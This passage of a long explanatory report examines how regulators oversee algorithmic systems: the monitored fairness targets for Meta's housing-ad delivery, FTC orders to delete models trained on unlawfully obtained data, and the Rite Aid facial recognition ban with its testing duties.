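A second set of slightly lower targets applied to all ads with at least 300 impressions, and Meta met those too. It beat the targets in the table by 3.4 to 7.8 percentage points. The letter didn't include a figure for how many ads would have met the limits before the system existed, so these results alone can't show how much Meta improved. The targets stopped rising after 2023, although the margins suggest Meta could have met higher ones.

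Guidehouse, a consulting firm, was the independent reviewer. The agreement included some protection against a friendly reviewer. Neither side could propose a firm that had already worked for it on the matter, candidates had to disclose five years of other work for either side, and the government could put forward its own candidate. Even so, Meta proposed Guidehouse and paid it, and the Justice Department consented to the choice.

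For each housing ad, Meta gave Guidehouse the number of impressions each group had received and the number the eligible audience had received from all ads. Guidehouse recalculated every variance and the coverage, and its results matched Meta's exactly. This rules out arithmetic errors but does little to show whether the data Meta supplied were accurate.

Guidehouse had no data on individual users. To test the earlier steps, it invented 10 million users and 10,000 housing ads, had Meta run them through its sampling and race estimates, and compared Meta's output with its own. It found the methods reasonable, though somewhat sensitive to Meta's choices. When Guidehouse raised the minimum probability for assigning a race from 50% to 60%, the share of invented ads with at least 300 impressions that fell within the 10% limit rose from 78.6% to 80.5%. That shift matters because the targets are only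 a few points below the results.

Guidehouse also looked at gaps in the real data. In about 1.7% of ads, Meta's total count of impressions by sex differed from its total by race by more than 20%, mostly because it did not know the sex or race of some users. Guidehouse recalculated coverage as if every ad with a serious data problem had failed. For the larger ads, coverage by race at the 10% limit fell only from 85.5% to 85.3%, so Meta still passed.

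This was a much better check than PricewaterhouseCoopers' assessments under the 2012 privacy order, because Guidehouse could verify whether Meta had reached a numerical target. But Guidehouse ran no test ads and, according to Imana and colleagues, received no information on what advertisers paid. No one examined Meta's position on either matter until researchers bought their own ads.

The agreement set no fine for missing a target and left the choice of any court remedy to a judge. After one failure, Meta had to explain the cause and its remedy to the reviewer and the government. After two failures in a row, covering eight months, either side could start a dispute process that required at least 60 days of talks before the government went to court. These terms were not tested during the five reporting periods to August 2024, because Guidehouse verified that Meta had complied in all of them.

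### A test from outside the company

Imana and colleagues tested the system without help from Meta. An advertiser switches the system on by declaring that an ad is for housing, so the researchers ran pairs of identical ads and declared only one ad in each pair as housing. Because leaving real housing ads undeclared would have broken Meta's rules, they used six other ads: one for a hair product, one for golf, two for education, one for insurance and one for a financial product. Each ad had a budget of $20 and ran for 24 hours.

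The audiences were lists of 30,000 North Carolina voters, with equal numbers of Black and white men and women. Meta tells advertisers where their ads appeared but not the race of the people who saw them, so the researchers took Black voters from some parts of the state and white voters from others, and used viewers' locations to infer their race. With six ads, three audiences, and separate tests for race and sex, they had 36 pairs.

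The variance by race was above 10% in all 18 tests without the system, but below 10% in all 18 with it, and below 5% in 15 of them. The results for sex were less striking because the variance was already below 5% without the system in 15 of the 18 tests.

The method is partly circular because the researchers could not see Meta's eligible ratios and estimated them by averaging the audiences of the ads that ran with the system on. Those ads were bound to be fairly close to their own average. A separate check makes this less worrying. About 43% of the accounts that Meta matched to the voter lists belonged to Black users, and the system sent 42% of impressions to Black users. The ads without the system were well away from that figure. The share for the hair product, for example, was 60–65%, which is far from any reasonable baseline.

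So the settlement changed how the software distributed ads, at least for the small campaigns in the test. The ads averaged about 1,500 impressions each, and the test does not show how the system treats a campaign with a million.

The results for job and credit ads are especially useful for judging settlements because the agreement covered only housing ads, although Meta had said it would extend the system to the other two. The researchers ran the hair product ad under each label on three audiences. It went to Black users 43–44% of the time when declared as housing and 55–60% of the time when declared as a job or credit ad, which was much closer to the result with no system. The variance for job and credit ads stayed above the 10% limit that applied to housing.

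One ad tested on three audiences is a small sample. Meta may also have set looser goals for job and credit ads, but it had not published any, so nobody outside the company could hold it to them. Still, the comparison gives critics of voluntary commitments unusually direct evidence. It involves the same company and the same ad, and the system worked well only where Meta had to meet a target that a court could enforce.

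### What the targets left out

The agreement counts impressions rather than people. Imana and colleagues give the example of an ad that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times. Each sex has half the impressions, so the variance against a balanced audience is zero, even though only one woman saw the ad. Measuring variance by the number of different people who saw the ad would remove the problem, and Meta already reports this number, known as reach, to advertisers.

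The coverage targets also count every ad above the minimum size equally, whether it has 1,000 impressions or a million. Since 19% of ads could miss the 10% limit for race, Meta could in principle have met the target while letting the largest ads miss the limit. To see how much this might matter, the researchers used about 32,900 US political ads from 2024 as a stand-in for housing ads. The largest 19% carried 78.9% of the 1.3 billion impressions. The largest 39%, the share that could miss the stricter 5% limit, carried 90.3%.

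These figures measure how much freedom the terms allowed Meta, and the researchers offer no evidence that Meta used it. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* stated that the system would operate on all housing ads. Political campaigns may also be more uneven in size than housing campaigns. But the gap was easy to close, because Guidehouse already had the impression counts for each ad and could have checked whether the misses were mostly large ads. A target weighted by impressions would also have closed it.

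The targets still allowed levelling down, in which a company makes two groups equal by giving the better-served group less. They did not require the total number of people who saw an ad to stay the same. In four of six tests of the hair product ad, both groups saw less of it once the system was on. In a fifth, one group saw much less of it and the other did not gain a similar amount. Showing housing ads equally but to fewer people would be a poor result for those looking for somewhere to live.

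Ebadolahi (2025) adds in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, an explainer for the campaign group Upturn, that the system covers only race and sex, while the complaint also alleged discrimination by religion, disability and family status. The system can also fail to detect disparities in combinations of race and sex. If half of an ad's impressions go to Black women and half to white men, the shares by race and by sex can both match the eligible audience even though no Black men or white women saw the ad.

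### Who bore the cost

Across the 36 pairs, the ads with the system on reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02%. Meta collected the same $20 either way, so the advertiser got a smaller audience for the same money. Meta paid to build the system and employ the reviewer, but the ongoing burden of correcting its software fell on the landlords, lenders and agents who advertised, and on users who saw fewer ads. Advertisers couldn't tell, because Meta does not report the adjustments to them.

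The researchers argue that the loss of about 10% in reach was avoidable, though it might be acceptable if it ended a discriminatory skew. In another 36 comparisons, they split each $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for white men, white women, Black men and Black women. In the great majority of cases, this reached more people in every group than the Variance Reduction System did for the same money.

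Splitting the budget would be difficult to apply. Advertisers usually do not know the race of the people they want to reach, so Meta would have to sort individual users by inferred race. That conflicts with the agreement's approach, in which Meta used estimates of race only in totals, and it could invite a new legal challenge for treating people differently by race. The researchers present splitting the budget as a sign that better designs exist, and it is convincing for that purpose. The agreement gave Meta no reason to look for a better design, since the reviewer would have given it no extra credit for a cheaper or more generous system.

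Kristen Clarke, who led the Justice Department's civil rights division, said in January 2023 that federal monitoring of Meta should send "a strong signal to other tech companies". The penalty was $115,054, Meta could pass its compliance costs on to customers, and the software changed only after about six years of complaints. The prospect of years of court supervision may have worried other platforms more than the money, but the settlement gave them little financial reason to act before the government did.

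### After June 27, 2026

The agreement was due to end on June 27, 2026, but there is little public evidence about its last two years. The Department of Justice's page on the case was last updated in January 2025. It lists five reports from Guidehouse, the last from October 2024, with a revision that December. The page has no results for the five later four-month periods that ended before the agreement did.

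The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* shows no court filings between January 2023 and November 2025. During that time, neither side took a dispute to the judge or asked him to end the agreement early, even as the federal government retreated from discrimination cases based on outcomes. The lack of filings is consistent with Meta meeting its targets, but also with the government no longer monitoring them.

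It is not publicly known whether Meta still runs the system on housing ads. Its duties under the agreement, including the ban on Special Ad Audiences for housing, ended with the agreement's term, so Meta could then raise the permitted variance or switch the system off without a breach. The government permanently released its old claims, so the Justice Department would have to bring a new case over new conduct, and it would no longer receive the reports that might show a case was needed. Researchers can still repeat the $20 tests for as long as Meta lets advertisers declare an ad as housing.

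## Federal Trade Commission orders to delete models

The Justice Department let Meta keep its advertising software and set targets for the results, but the FTC has required some companies to delete their software. This remedy, called model deletion or algorithmic disgorgement, usually covers models built from unlawfully obtained data. The FTC first used it in 2019 and has obtained it almost entirely through settlements.

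### Why the FTC turned to deletion

The FTC brings most of its privacy cases under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive practices. It generally cannot fine a company for a first violation, as with Facebook in 2012, unless the company also broke certain other laws, such as the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). In 2021 the FTC told the World Privacy Forum, a campaign group, that it was still urging Congress to allow penalties for first offences.

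The FTC lost another option in April 2021, when the Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the agency could not use its main power to sue in federal court to make companies hand back their profits. In a review on Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend new scholarship, Margot Kaminski suggests that two commissioners, Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Slaughter, may have been building a replacement for the tools the agency was losing. But the FTC had already used deletion in 2019 and proposed it again in January 2021, so the ruling may explain why the agency came to use it more often, though not why it started.

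According to *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (Goland, 2024), the FTC used to make violators delete the data and sometimes pay a fine. This left a gap, because a trained model stores patterns from the data as numbers and no longer needs the data itself. A company that deleted its photos after training could therefore keep the model. According to *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (Lee, 2025), it could even share the model with people who don't know what data it was trained on.

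Chopra complained that commissioners had let violators keep technologies that "derive much of their value from ill-gotten data" (quoted in the World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent-setting face recognition settlement*). Slaughter compared deletion to making a company give up money earned by deceiving customers (Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data* (2021)). The comparison is a little loose, because the FTC can return money to customers, while deleting a model benefits nobody directly.

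### The Cambridge Analytica order

The first order against a company came from a Commission ruling, not a settlement. Cambridge Analytica filed for bankruptcy in May 2018, more than a year before the FTC issued its complaint, and never answered the complaint. Commissioner Noah Phillips explained in *Opinion of the Commission* that under the agency's rules, a company that doesn't answer gives up its right to contest the allegations. The commissioners accepted the allegations as facts and ruled against the company in November 2019. These findings have more formal weight than the allegations in a consent order, but they probably would not support issue preclusion, because nobody had litigated them.

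Aleksandr Kogan, who built the quiz app, and Alexander Nix, Cambridge Analytica's former chief executive, settled in July 2019 and agreed to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from it.

Kogan used the answers and Facebook "likes" of people who took his survey to train an algorithm that predicted personality from likes alone. He could then score their friends, who had not taken the survey. Cambridge Analytica matched the scores to voter records. Deleting only the Facebook data would have left the company with the scores and a tool for producing more.

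The FTC's *Final Order* therefore covered any work product, "including any algorithms or equations", that came even partly from the data. The company had to destroy it all within ten days of the order taking effect, or of getting it back if a government agency held it. It also had to swear that it had done so and name everyone who had received the data. The names mattered because an earlier certification had not ensured that every copy was deleted. In December 2015 Facebook had told Kogan and the Cambridge Analytica group to delete the data. Kogan and an affiliated company certified that they had, but the FTC found that other people or companies still held the data, or models based on it.

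The order could hardly deter Cambridge Analytica, which had already collapsed. It mattered because the FTC soon adapted the wording for a company still in business.

### Everalbum

Everalbum, a San Francisco company, launched a photo storage app called Ever in 2015. In February 2017 it added a feature that grouped users' photos by the faces in them. The Washington Legal Foundation (2021) noted that the company turned on face recognition by default. Until April 2019, only users in Texas, Illinois, Washington State and the European Union had a choice. According to the FTC, the company's website nonetheless implied that Everalbum would not use face recognition unless the user had turned it on.

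The app began with publicly available face recognition software, but the company soon developed its own. The FTC alleged in its complaint that between September 2017 and August 2019 Everalbum combined millions of faces from users' photos with images from public datasets to make four new training datasets. It built a model from the fourth and used it in the app and in security, access control and payment products sold under its business brand, Paravision. The law firm Skadden (2021) pointed out that the fourth dataset left out users who had neither switched the feature on nor agreed to it in a pop-up message. The company also allegedly kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, after promising to delete them.

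The FTC announced a settlement in January 2021 and made it final in May. Under the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, Everalbum neither admitted nor denied the allegations. It paid nothing, but it had to delete:

- within 30 days, all photos and videos from users who had asked to deactivate their accounts;
- within 90 days, the face embeddings (numerical descriptions of faces) of users who had not expressly consented to them;
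- within 90 days, any models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from Ever's users.

The Washington Legal Foundation thought this was the first FTC settlement to require a company to delete such technology, but Kogan and Nix had already agreed to similar terms in 2019.

The clause on models is much broader than the clause on embeddings. It covers data from all of Ever's users, so Everalbum had to delete the model built from the fourth dataset even though it had tried to leave out people who had not agreed. There is a case for that breadth, since users cannot consent for the friends and relatives in their photos, and a simple rule spares the FTC from sorting lawful faces from unlawful ones. But under the order, Everalbum would have gained nothing from being more careful with its last dataset.

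Everalbum had to confirm each deletion to the FTC in a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury. It could keep material that another law or a court required it to preserve, if it explained why. It also had to file a compliance report after a year and, for the next 20 years, answer requests for records within ten days. The order did not provide for an independent reviewer or a technical test.

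Everalbum closed the app in the autumn of 2020, months before the settlement, and in September 2020 released a new model that it said used no Ever data. The order "mirrors the course we had already set", a representative told the trade site Biometric Update in *FTC declares facial recognition surveillance tech dangerous, warns against federal privacy pre-emption*. The investigation may have prompted the change, but the company has not said so. It renamed itself Paravision in September 2021.

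Paravision told the FTC in its 2022 compliance report that it now trained its models on public datasets, on images of employees who had agreed in writing, and on images bought from suppliers outside the United States and the European Economic Area. Those suppliers had to promise that they had obtained consent. The company said that its technology ranked among the best in the world in independent tests and that it was selling to businesses and governments. It no longer had any consumer products, so the order's requirement to get users' consent did not apply to anything it sold.

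Everalbum therefore had to replace its model but kept its engineers, its business and its place in the market. That is a better result for the people in the photos than the older remedy would have been, assuming the company deleted everything, which the public has little means of checking. The FTC agreed to publish the compliance report after the World Privacy Forum had spent years asking for such reports, according to the group's *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case*. The report's only sentence on deletion confirms that the company submitted its sworn statements on time. It does not state how many models the company destroyed, how it identified them or whether customers had copies.

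### Kurbo and the later orders

The next case, a 2022 settlement with WW International (formerly Weight Watchers), added a civil penalty because the allegations fell under COPPA. WW owned Kurbo, a weight-tracking service for children as young as eight. The FTC alleged that Kurbo collected children's information without properly telling their parents or getting their consent, and kept it too long. The settlement also required WW to destroy the data of children whose parents had not consented, along with any model developed from information collected from children through the service.

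The FTC had not alleged that Kurbo trained any algorithm on the data, as Lee notes. The clause may have required WW to destroy nothing at all. This matters when counting deletion orders, because a company with no model gives up nothing by agreeing to delete one. Lee counted at least nine settlements with such terms after Cambridge Analytica, in cases that included these:

| Final order | Company | Main allegation | Money |
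|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Everalbum | Misled users about face recognition | None |
| 2022 | Kurbo (WW) | Collected children's data without parents' consent | Civil penalty |
| 2023 | Edmodo, a school platform | Collected children's data without parents' consent | Civil penalty |
| 2023 | Ring, a maker of home cameras | Gave staff and contractors access to customers' videos | Payment under a court order |
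| 2024 | Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain | Used face recognition unfairly | None |

The FTC has never had to defend the remedy in court against a company that refused it, and some lawyers doubt that it has the power to impose deletion without the company's agreement. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025), as summarized by Kaminski, defends that power by arguing that the Supreme Court's 2021 ruling concerned payments for past conduct, while deletion is an instruction about future conduct. In 2022 the FTC suggested writing the remedy into a regulation. Until a court rules, both sides have a reason to settle, the FTC to avoid losing the power and the company to avoid a trial.

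Other plaintiffs have had less success. When Texas sued Meta in 2022 for running face recognition on users' photos, it asked the court to order the destruction of any algorithm trained on the photos. The case ended in a settlement that did not require this.

### Which models come from the data?

The Everalbum wording works well for a model that a company trained from scratch on users' photos, but most commercial models have a more complicated history. A company might take a model trained on public images and fine-tune it, meaning train it further, on its users' photos. The order covers the fine-tuned version but not the original, so a company that kept a copy of the original can go back to it. If instead the original model was trained on the unlawful data and ten other firms fine-tuned it for their own products, all ten resulting models were developed "in part" from that data.

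A deletion order may also fail to reach every copy of a model, because a trained model is a file and a customer may run its own copy. Everalbum's order bound the company and people acting together with it, but did not expressly require the company to recall models from its customers. In some later settlements, beginning with Rite Aid's, the FTC required companies to tell third parties that had received the data to delete it.

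Distillation, in which a company trains a new model on the outputs of an old one, is a harder case still. If Everalbum had run its old model on a million lawfully bought photos and trained a new model to give the same answers, the new model would have reproduced much of what the old one learned without processing any photos from Ever. A lawyer could argue that the company hadn't used biometric information from Ever's users to develop it. A lawyer could make the same argument for a company that used the photos only to choose between models or to set the threshold for a match. The Cambridge Analytica order would cover a distilled model more easily because it applied to anything that "originated, in whole or in part" from the data.

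A sworn certificate of deletion puts the person who signs it at risk of prosecution, which makes it more reliable than the private assurances Facebook accepted in the Cambridge Analytica affair. But its accuracy depends on the company's records. To check it, an investigator would want an inventory of every model with its training data and parent models, then the storage logs and backups that show whether the files are gone. A company that never kept such an inventory could honestly swear that it had deleted everything when it had missed some models.

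Investigators can also test the models that remain. A model often behaves differently on examples it trained on, for instance by matching those faces with unusual confidence. An investigator could compare a surviving model's results on some of the original photos with its results on similar photos that the company never had. A clear difference would be strong evidence of a breach, but finding none would prove little, especially for a distilled model.

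Such a test needs some of the original photos, but the order required Everalbum to destroy the photos from deactivated accounts 60 days before the deadline for destroying the models. A reviewer could keep a small sealed sample for testing, though this would mean keeping images that people had asked the company to erase. Guidehouse could recalculate a result from figures when it checked Meta's housing advertisements, but the deletion terms in the Everalbum order gave outsiders nothing similar to check.

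### Lee's two kinds of deletion

Lee argues that regulators have been using one name for two remedies. Under data-based deletion, a company that collected data unlawfully should not keep what it built from that data, whatever the model does. Lee compares this to the rule that bars prosecutors from using evidence from an illegal police search. Use-based deletion responds to what a model does to people, even if the company trained it lawfully, and works more like the recall of a dangerous product.

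Her example of a good candidate for use-based deletion is Amazon's CV-screening tool, which marked down CVs containing the word "women's". Amazon tried to correct the tool but could not guarantee that it would not discriminate in other ways, and scrapped it voluntarily. No FTC order has yet been purely use-based. The Rite Aid order comes closest, since the FTC objected to how the company used face recognition, but its deletion clause still covered models built from the data the system had collected.

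Lee objects to deletion partly because the penalty may not fall on the wrongdoer. If one firm collects data illegally and another unknowingly trains a model on it, deletion punishes only the second firm, because the first has no model to lose. Rite Aid, which bought its software from vendors, was in a similar position to the first firm. Deletion can also hurt bystanders. Many products now run on a few large general-purpose models, so destroying one because of a biased CV screener built on it would also disable an email summarizer that harmed nobody.

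Her remaining objection is that the FTC compares the unlawful model with no model at all, when the company could often have built nearly the same thing without the unlawful data. For example, she says OpenAI's GPT-4 would be about as valuable if its training data had left out Shakespeare. But a legal assistant built by fine-tuning GPT-4 on 30,000 legal questions probably gets most of its value from those questions, even though they are a tiny share of the data. Paravision shows that a company that can retrain on other data may lose little from a deletion order, which may then do little to deter it.

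These objections are strongest against deleting large shared models, which the FTC has not yet ordered. Everalbum collected the data, trained the model and sold it, so deletion penalized the company responsible. Lee accepts that deletion suited Cambridge Analytica for the same reason. In an August 2026 episode of the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Frazier and Lee (2026) discussed alternatives including machine unlearning, which alters a model so that it behaves as if it had never processed certain data. Unlearning would spare the bystanders, but a regulator would find it even harder to verify than deletion, because the model would still exist.

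### Is deletion out of proportion?

Wilf-Townsend calls the FTC's approach a "no bad bytes" rule, because any amount of unlawful data is enough to require deleting the whole model. In an early version of his argument, *Ordering Model Deletion* (2024), he gave the New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI as a case where deletion would probably be disproportionate. He proposes that courts and agencies ask how much of a model's value came from the unlawful data. If little of it did, they could still order deletion after weighing the company's culpability, who would suffer, and whether a milder remedy such as filtering or unlearning would be enough.

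The invented figures below illustrate both his concern and the opposite one. If a company retrains after a deletion order, it loses the advantage the unlawful data gave it and pays for the retraining. The figures leave out what it earned before it was caught.

| | Face recognition firm | Large language model |
|---|---|---|
| Value with the unlawful data | $50m | $10bn |
| Value after retraining without it | $45m | $9.99bn |
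| Advantage from the data | $5m | $10m |
| Cost of retraining | $2m | $200m |
| Cost of deletion | $7m | $210m |
| Chance of detection needed to deter | 71% | 5% |

Deletion costs the language model company 21 times what it gained. It costs the face recognition firm only slightly more than the gain, so the firm would expect to profit unless it thought it had at least a 71% chance of getting caught. The rule is therefore too harsh where retraining is expensive and too weak where it is cheap. A fine could make up for the weak penalty, which is a good argument for giving the FTC the power it has asked Congress for.

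Kaminski points out that Wilf-Townsend's test would remove one attraction of deletion, which is that nobody has to put a dollar value on a privacy violation. The company would also hold most of the evidence about what its data were worth.

Supporters of deletion orders think their severity is useful. CyberScoop's 2023 article *The FTC's biggest AI enforcement tool* quotes Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation and a former FTC adviser, who argued that large companies barely notice fines, but "the data and the models are where the money is". Ben Winters, then at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, added that the threat of deletion forces companies to track their data. A company that cannot show which models used which data may have to delete more models.

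This reply is convincing if the agency treats missing records as a reason to delete more. Everalbum's order did not do this, and it left the company to decide which models qualified. Under such an order, good records can work against a company because the FTC can see from them exactly what the company must destroy. A company with poor records can delete the obvious model and honestly swear that it knows of no others. Adding a presumption that missing records require more deletion would fix this with little extra work for the FTC.

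### OkCupid and Clarifai

The most recent case began in 2014, when Matthew Zeiler, the founder of the AI company Clarifai, asked for data from OkCupid, a dating site whose founders had invested in Clarifai. According to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026), OkCupid handed over nearly three million users' photos, with location and demographic details. It set no limits on how Clarifai could use them and did not tell the users, although its privacy policy ruled out such sharing. Clarifai used the photos to train face recognition models.

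The FTC opened an investigation after a 2019 New York Times article and announced a proposed settlement with OkCupid and Match Group on March 30, 2026. The companies would pay nothing. Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement*, a law firm's summary, describes a 20-year ban on misrepresenting how the companies handle data, along with routine reporting and record-keeping requirements. Unlike many earlier orders, this one does not require a privacy programme.

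Clarifai certified to the FTC on April 7 that it had deleted the data. On April 16 it told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, that it had also deleted any models trained on the data and had not shared the data with anyone else.

The settlement, which covers OkCupid and Match, did not require this deletion. Hughes and Whitford (2026) reported in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* that it does not order the deletion of any data. The FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing and has announced no order against it. The certificate suggests that the FTC had asked for the deletion, or at least wanted proof of it, but neither side has published the terms of any such request.

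So the users got roughly what a deletion order would have given them, but twelve years late and without the enforcement powers. If Clarifai had kept a model, the FTC could not seek penalties for breach of an order and would have to build a new case, perhaps over a false statement. Clarifai has not disclosed how long it used the models. Any from 2014 had probably lost most of their commercial value by 2026, and any later models Clarifai derived from them would raise the questions about fine-tuning and distillation again.

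In a similar case in January 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator found that the payment services KakaoPay and Apple Pay had passed the data of about 40 million people to Alipay without proper consent. Alipay had used the data to build a model that scored how likely each person was to run short of funds. The regulator fined KakaoPay and Apple Pay and ordered Alipay to destroy the model, whereas the FTC's settlement included neither a fine nor a deletion order against the company that received the data.

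On the day the FTC announced the OkCupid settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador told a privacy conference that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures". He kept "all options" open but wanted a remedy to "actually solve the problem". Hughes and Whitford noted that the FTC's $10 million children's privacy settlement with Disney had not required deletion either. The agency had also cancelled its consent order against Rytr, an AI writing service.

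Meador's test is reasonable, but the OkCupid settlement does badly on it because it left the photos and the models at Clarifai. His remark also weakens the supporters' main argument, since a company that expects the FTC to reserve deletion for extreme cases has less reason to pay for careful records of its training data.

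## Rite Aid's facial recognition ban

The FTC's settlement with OkCupid did not cover the outside company that had received OkCupid users' photos. The agency had faced a similar problem two years earlier with Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that used facial recognition software from two suppliers in its shops. That settlement combined model deletion with a five-year ban on the technology and a long list of testing requirements.

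Rite Aid used facial recognition from 2012 to 2020. It installed the systems in about 200 stores, according to a Reuters investigation reprinted by Insurance Journal in 2020. In its complaint, the FTC (2023) described how the technology worked, but no court has tested the allegations.

### How the system picked people out

Rite Aid and its suppliers built a database of "persons of interest", mainly people the company believed had stolen or tried to steal from a store. Each entry held a photo and, where known, a name, a year of birth and the alleged conduct. The photos included stills from security cameras, phone snapshots and pictures of driving licences. Rite Aid trained security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible". It enrolled at least tens of thousands of people and generally kept their photos indefinitely.

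Cameras tried to capture the face of everyone who walked in, and the software compared each face with the database. It gave every possible match a confidence score. If the score passed a threshold Rite Aid had chosen with its suppliers, employees got a phone alert with the two images and an instruction. They generally did not see the score, so a marginal match looked the same as a strong one. For most entries the instruction was "Approach and Identify", which meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if they refused.

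Employees were supposed to act only if they believed the match. But their training lasted an hour or two at most and didn't cover how to compare faces, and in nearly all cases there was no record that they had taken it. Under company policy, they were also supposed to call out the person's name first, but by July 2020 most entries had no name. Employees recorded thousands of times when they asked someone to leave based on an entry with no name. When an alert called only for observing or serving a customer, they recorded asking the person to leave more often than observing.

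Rite Aid did not tell customers about any of this, and it ordered employees not to reveal it to customers or the press.

### How often it was wrong

Rite Aid never measured its facial recognition system's error rate. Employees had to record the outcome of each alert, but between December 2019 and July 2020 they left about two thirds of the outcomes blank. Even so, they recorded thousands of false matches in those months. The FTC found signs of many more by looking at where the alerts occurred. More than 5,000 came from stores over 100 miles from the one that had added the person to the database. One entry set off more than 900 alerts in five days, in over 130 stores across the country. Another, made in the Bronx in May 2020, produced over 1,000 alerts by July, 99% of them in or near Los Angeles.

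Bad photos were one cause. Rite Aid's rules called for evenly lit photos of people facing the camera without glasses. An employee told a supplier that most images from the facial recognition cameras were inadequate, partly because many incidents happened at night.

The size of the database probably mattered too. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people with probability *f*, and the database holds *N* people. The chance that an innocent shopper sets off an alert is then

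1 − (1 − f)^N, or roughly N × f when the result is small.

With invented figures of one in 10 million for *f* and 20,000 for *N*, that chance is 0.2%, so a store with 500 shoppers a day would get one false alert a day. If the store searched only 500 people enrolled nearby, it would get one every 40 days. Rite Aid therefore increased its errors by pushing for enrolments and sharing them across the country. Its actual alerts came at a rate similar to the one-a-day example. The FTC said the Bronx entry accounted for nearly 5% of all alerts in its period, which implies more than 20,000 alerts in about 11 weeks, or more than one per store per day.

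About 80% of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with facial recognition were in other areas. A store in one of those other areas was therefore about six times as likely to have it. Many facial recognition systems also produce more false matches for Black and Asian people and for women, and Rite Aid never checked whether its own did. The FTC's evidence that it did is indirect. Alerts with low confidence scores, which are more often wrong, were significantly more common in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group, and for entries with typically female names. Gizmodo reported that an employee in Detroit had told Reuters the earlier software "doesn't pick up Black people well".

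In one incident, employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl over a false match. In another, they called the police and told a Black woman to leave because the system had matched her to a photo that employees described as showing "a white lady with blonde hair".

### Rite Aid's reply

An internal Rite Aid presentation arguing for expanding the programme listed only one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance". In July 2020, a few days after Reuters sent Rite Aid its findings, the company told Reuters that it had stopped using the software. The FTC alleges that it stopped only because it knew Reuters was about to publish.

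When the FTC announced the settlement on December 19, 2023, Rite Aid replied that "we fundamentally disagree with the facial recognition allegations". It called the programme a pilot in a limited number of stores and said it had ended before the FTC began to investigate. That timing is consistent with the FTC's account. The word "pilot" is harder to accept, because the programme ran for about eight years and the complaint describes a separate small pilot before the wider rollout.

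In the settlement itself Rite Aid neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and no term stopped it from disputing them in public.

### The order, clause by clause

Rite Aid had filed for bankruptcy in October 2023, so two courts had to approve the deal. A federal judge in Philadelphia entered the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) on February 26, 2024. An attached order, which the FTC issued on March 5 in *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation*, sets out the detailed duties and was due to run for 20 years. Rite Aid paid nothing, and the customers it had wrongly accused received no compensation.

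For five years Rite Aid could not use facial recognition in any store, pharmacy or online shop, either directly or through someone else. It could still use other kinds of biometric surveillance, such as voice or gait recognition, subject to the testing terms. The ban needs no error threshold and is simple to enforce. But it took effect more than three and a half years after Rite Aid had stopped using facial recognition, so it could only prevent the company from resuming.

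The order gave Rite Aid 45 days to destroy the photos and videos, along with any data, models or algorithms derived from them, and swear to the FTC that it had done so. Within 60 days it had to identify every outside recipient of the material, except police and other government bodies, send each one the complaint and the order, tell it to delete the material and demand written confirmation. These recipients had not signed the order, so they probably would not have violated it by ignoring the request.

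Deletion protected the people in the database from further matches. It also destroyed records that some of them might have needed in a lawsuit, unless another law required Rite Aid to keep them. The order did not require the company to tell past customers that it had enrolled them, so most would never have known to ask for their records.

Rite Aid had to test any permitted biometric system before using it and every year afterwards, under conditions close to those in its stores and on people who had consented. The tests had to check results against independent evidence, such as identity documents, and compare error rates by race, sex, age and disability, alone and in combination. Rite Aid could use the system only if it had sound scientific evidence that the results were likely to be accurate. It also had to shut the system down if it found a risk of serious harm that it could not promptly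 remove. At least once a month, it had to remove any photo linked to two or more false matches. This rule would have led Rite Aid to remove the Bronx entry early if employees had recorded the outcomes.

These duties address the causes of the false accusations, but they are looser than the targets Meta accepted for housing ads. The order sets no maximum error rate, and Rite Aid would have run the tests and reported the results to its own board. The order also sets no minimum test size, although it asks for any "statistically significant" difference between groups. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the false alert rate is 0.2% for white shoppers and 0.4% for Black shoppers. A test with 1,000 volunteers from each group would be expected to produce two false alerts for white volunteers and four for Black volunteers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance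 of detecting the difference, Rite Aid would need about 12,000 volunteers from each group. A company could therefore run a small test and truthfully report that it found no significant difference.

Rite Aid had to give written notice to anyone it enrolled in a future system, with the reason and a way to complain, except where safety prevented it. It had to give similar notice to anyone its employees acted against because of a match, and to answer complaints within set deadlines. It also had to post signs in stores and delete biometric data within five years. Notice makes errors easier to detect, because a shopper who knows about a false match can challenge it.

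| Term | What it acts on | Effect in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year ban | The harm | Kept a system that was already off from returning |
| Deletion by Rite Aid | The harm | Done on a sworn statement |
| Deletion by suppliers | The harm | A request only |
| Testing and shutdown | The harm, in a future system | Could not apply to facial recognition during the ban |
| Notice and complaints | The harm, in a future system | Could not apply to facial recognition during the ban |
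| Data security programme and independent reviewer | Leaks of data, not false matches | Applied from 2024 |
| Written policies, board reports, signed receipts, yearly certificate | Paperwork | Applied from 2024 |

The independent reviewer covered only data security. Bedoya (2023), in *Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya*, called the order a "baseline" and warned that companies that break the law with such systems in future should be ready to accept an outside assessor for the systems themselves. He considered the settlement the strongest the FTC could get given its evidence and legal position.

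### What the 2010 order had done

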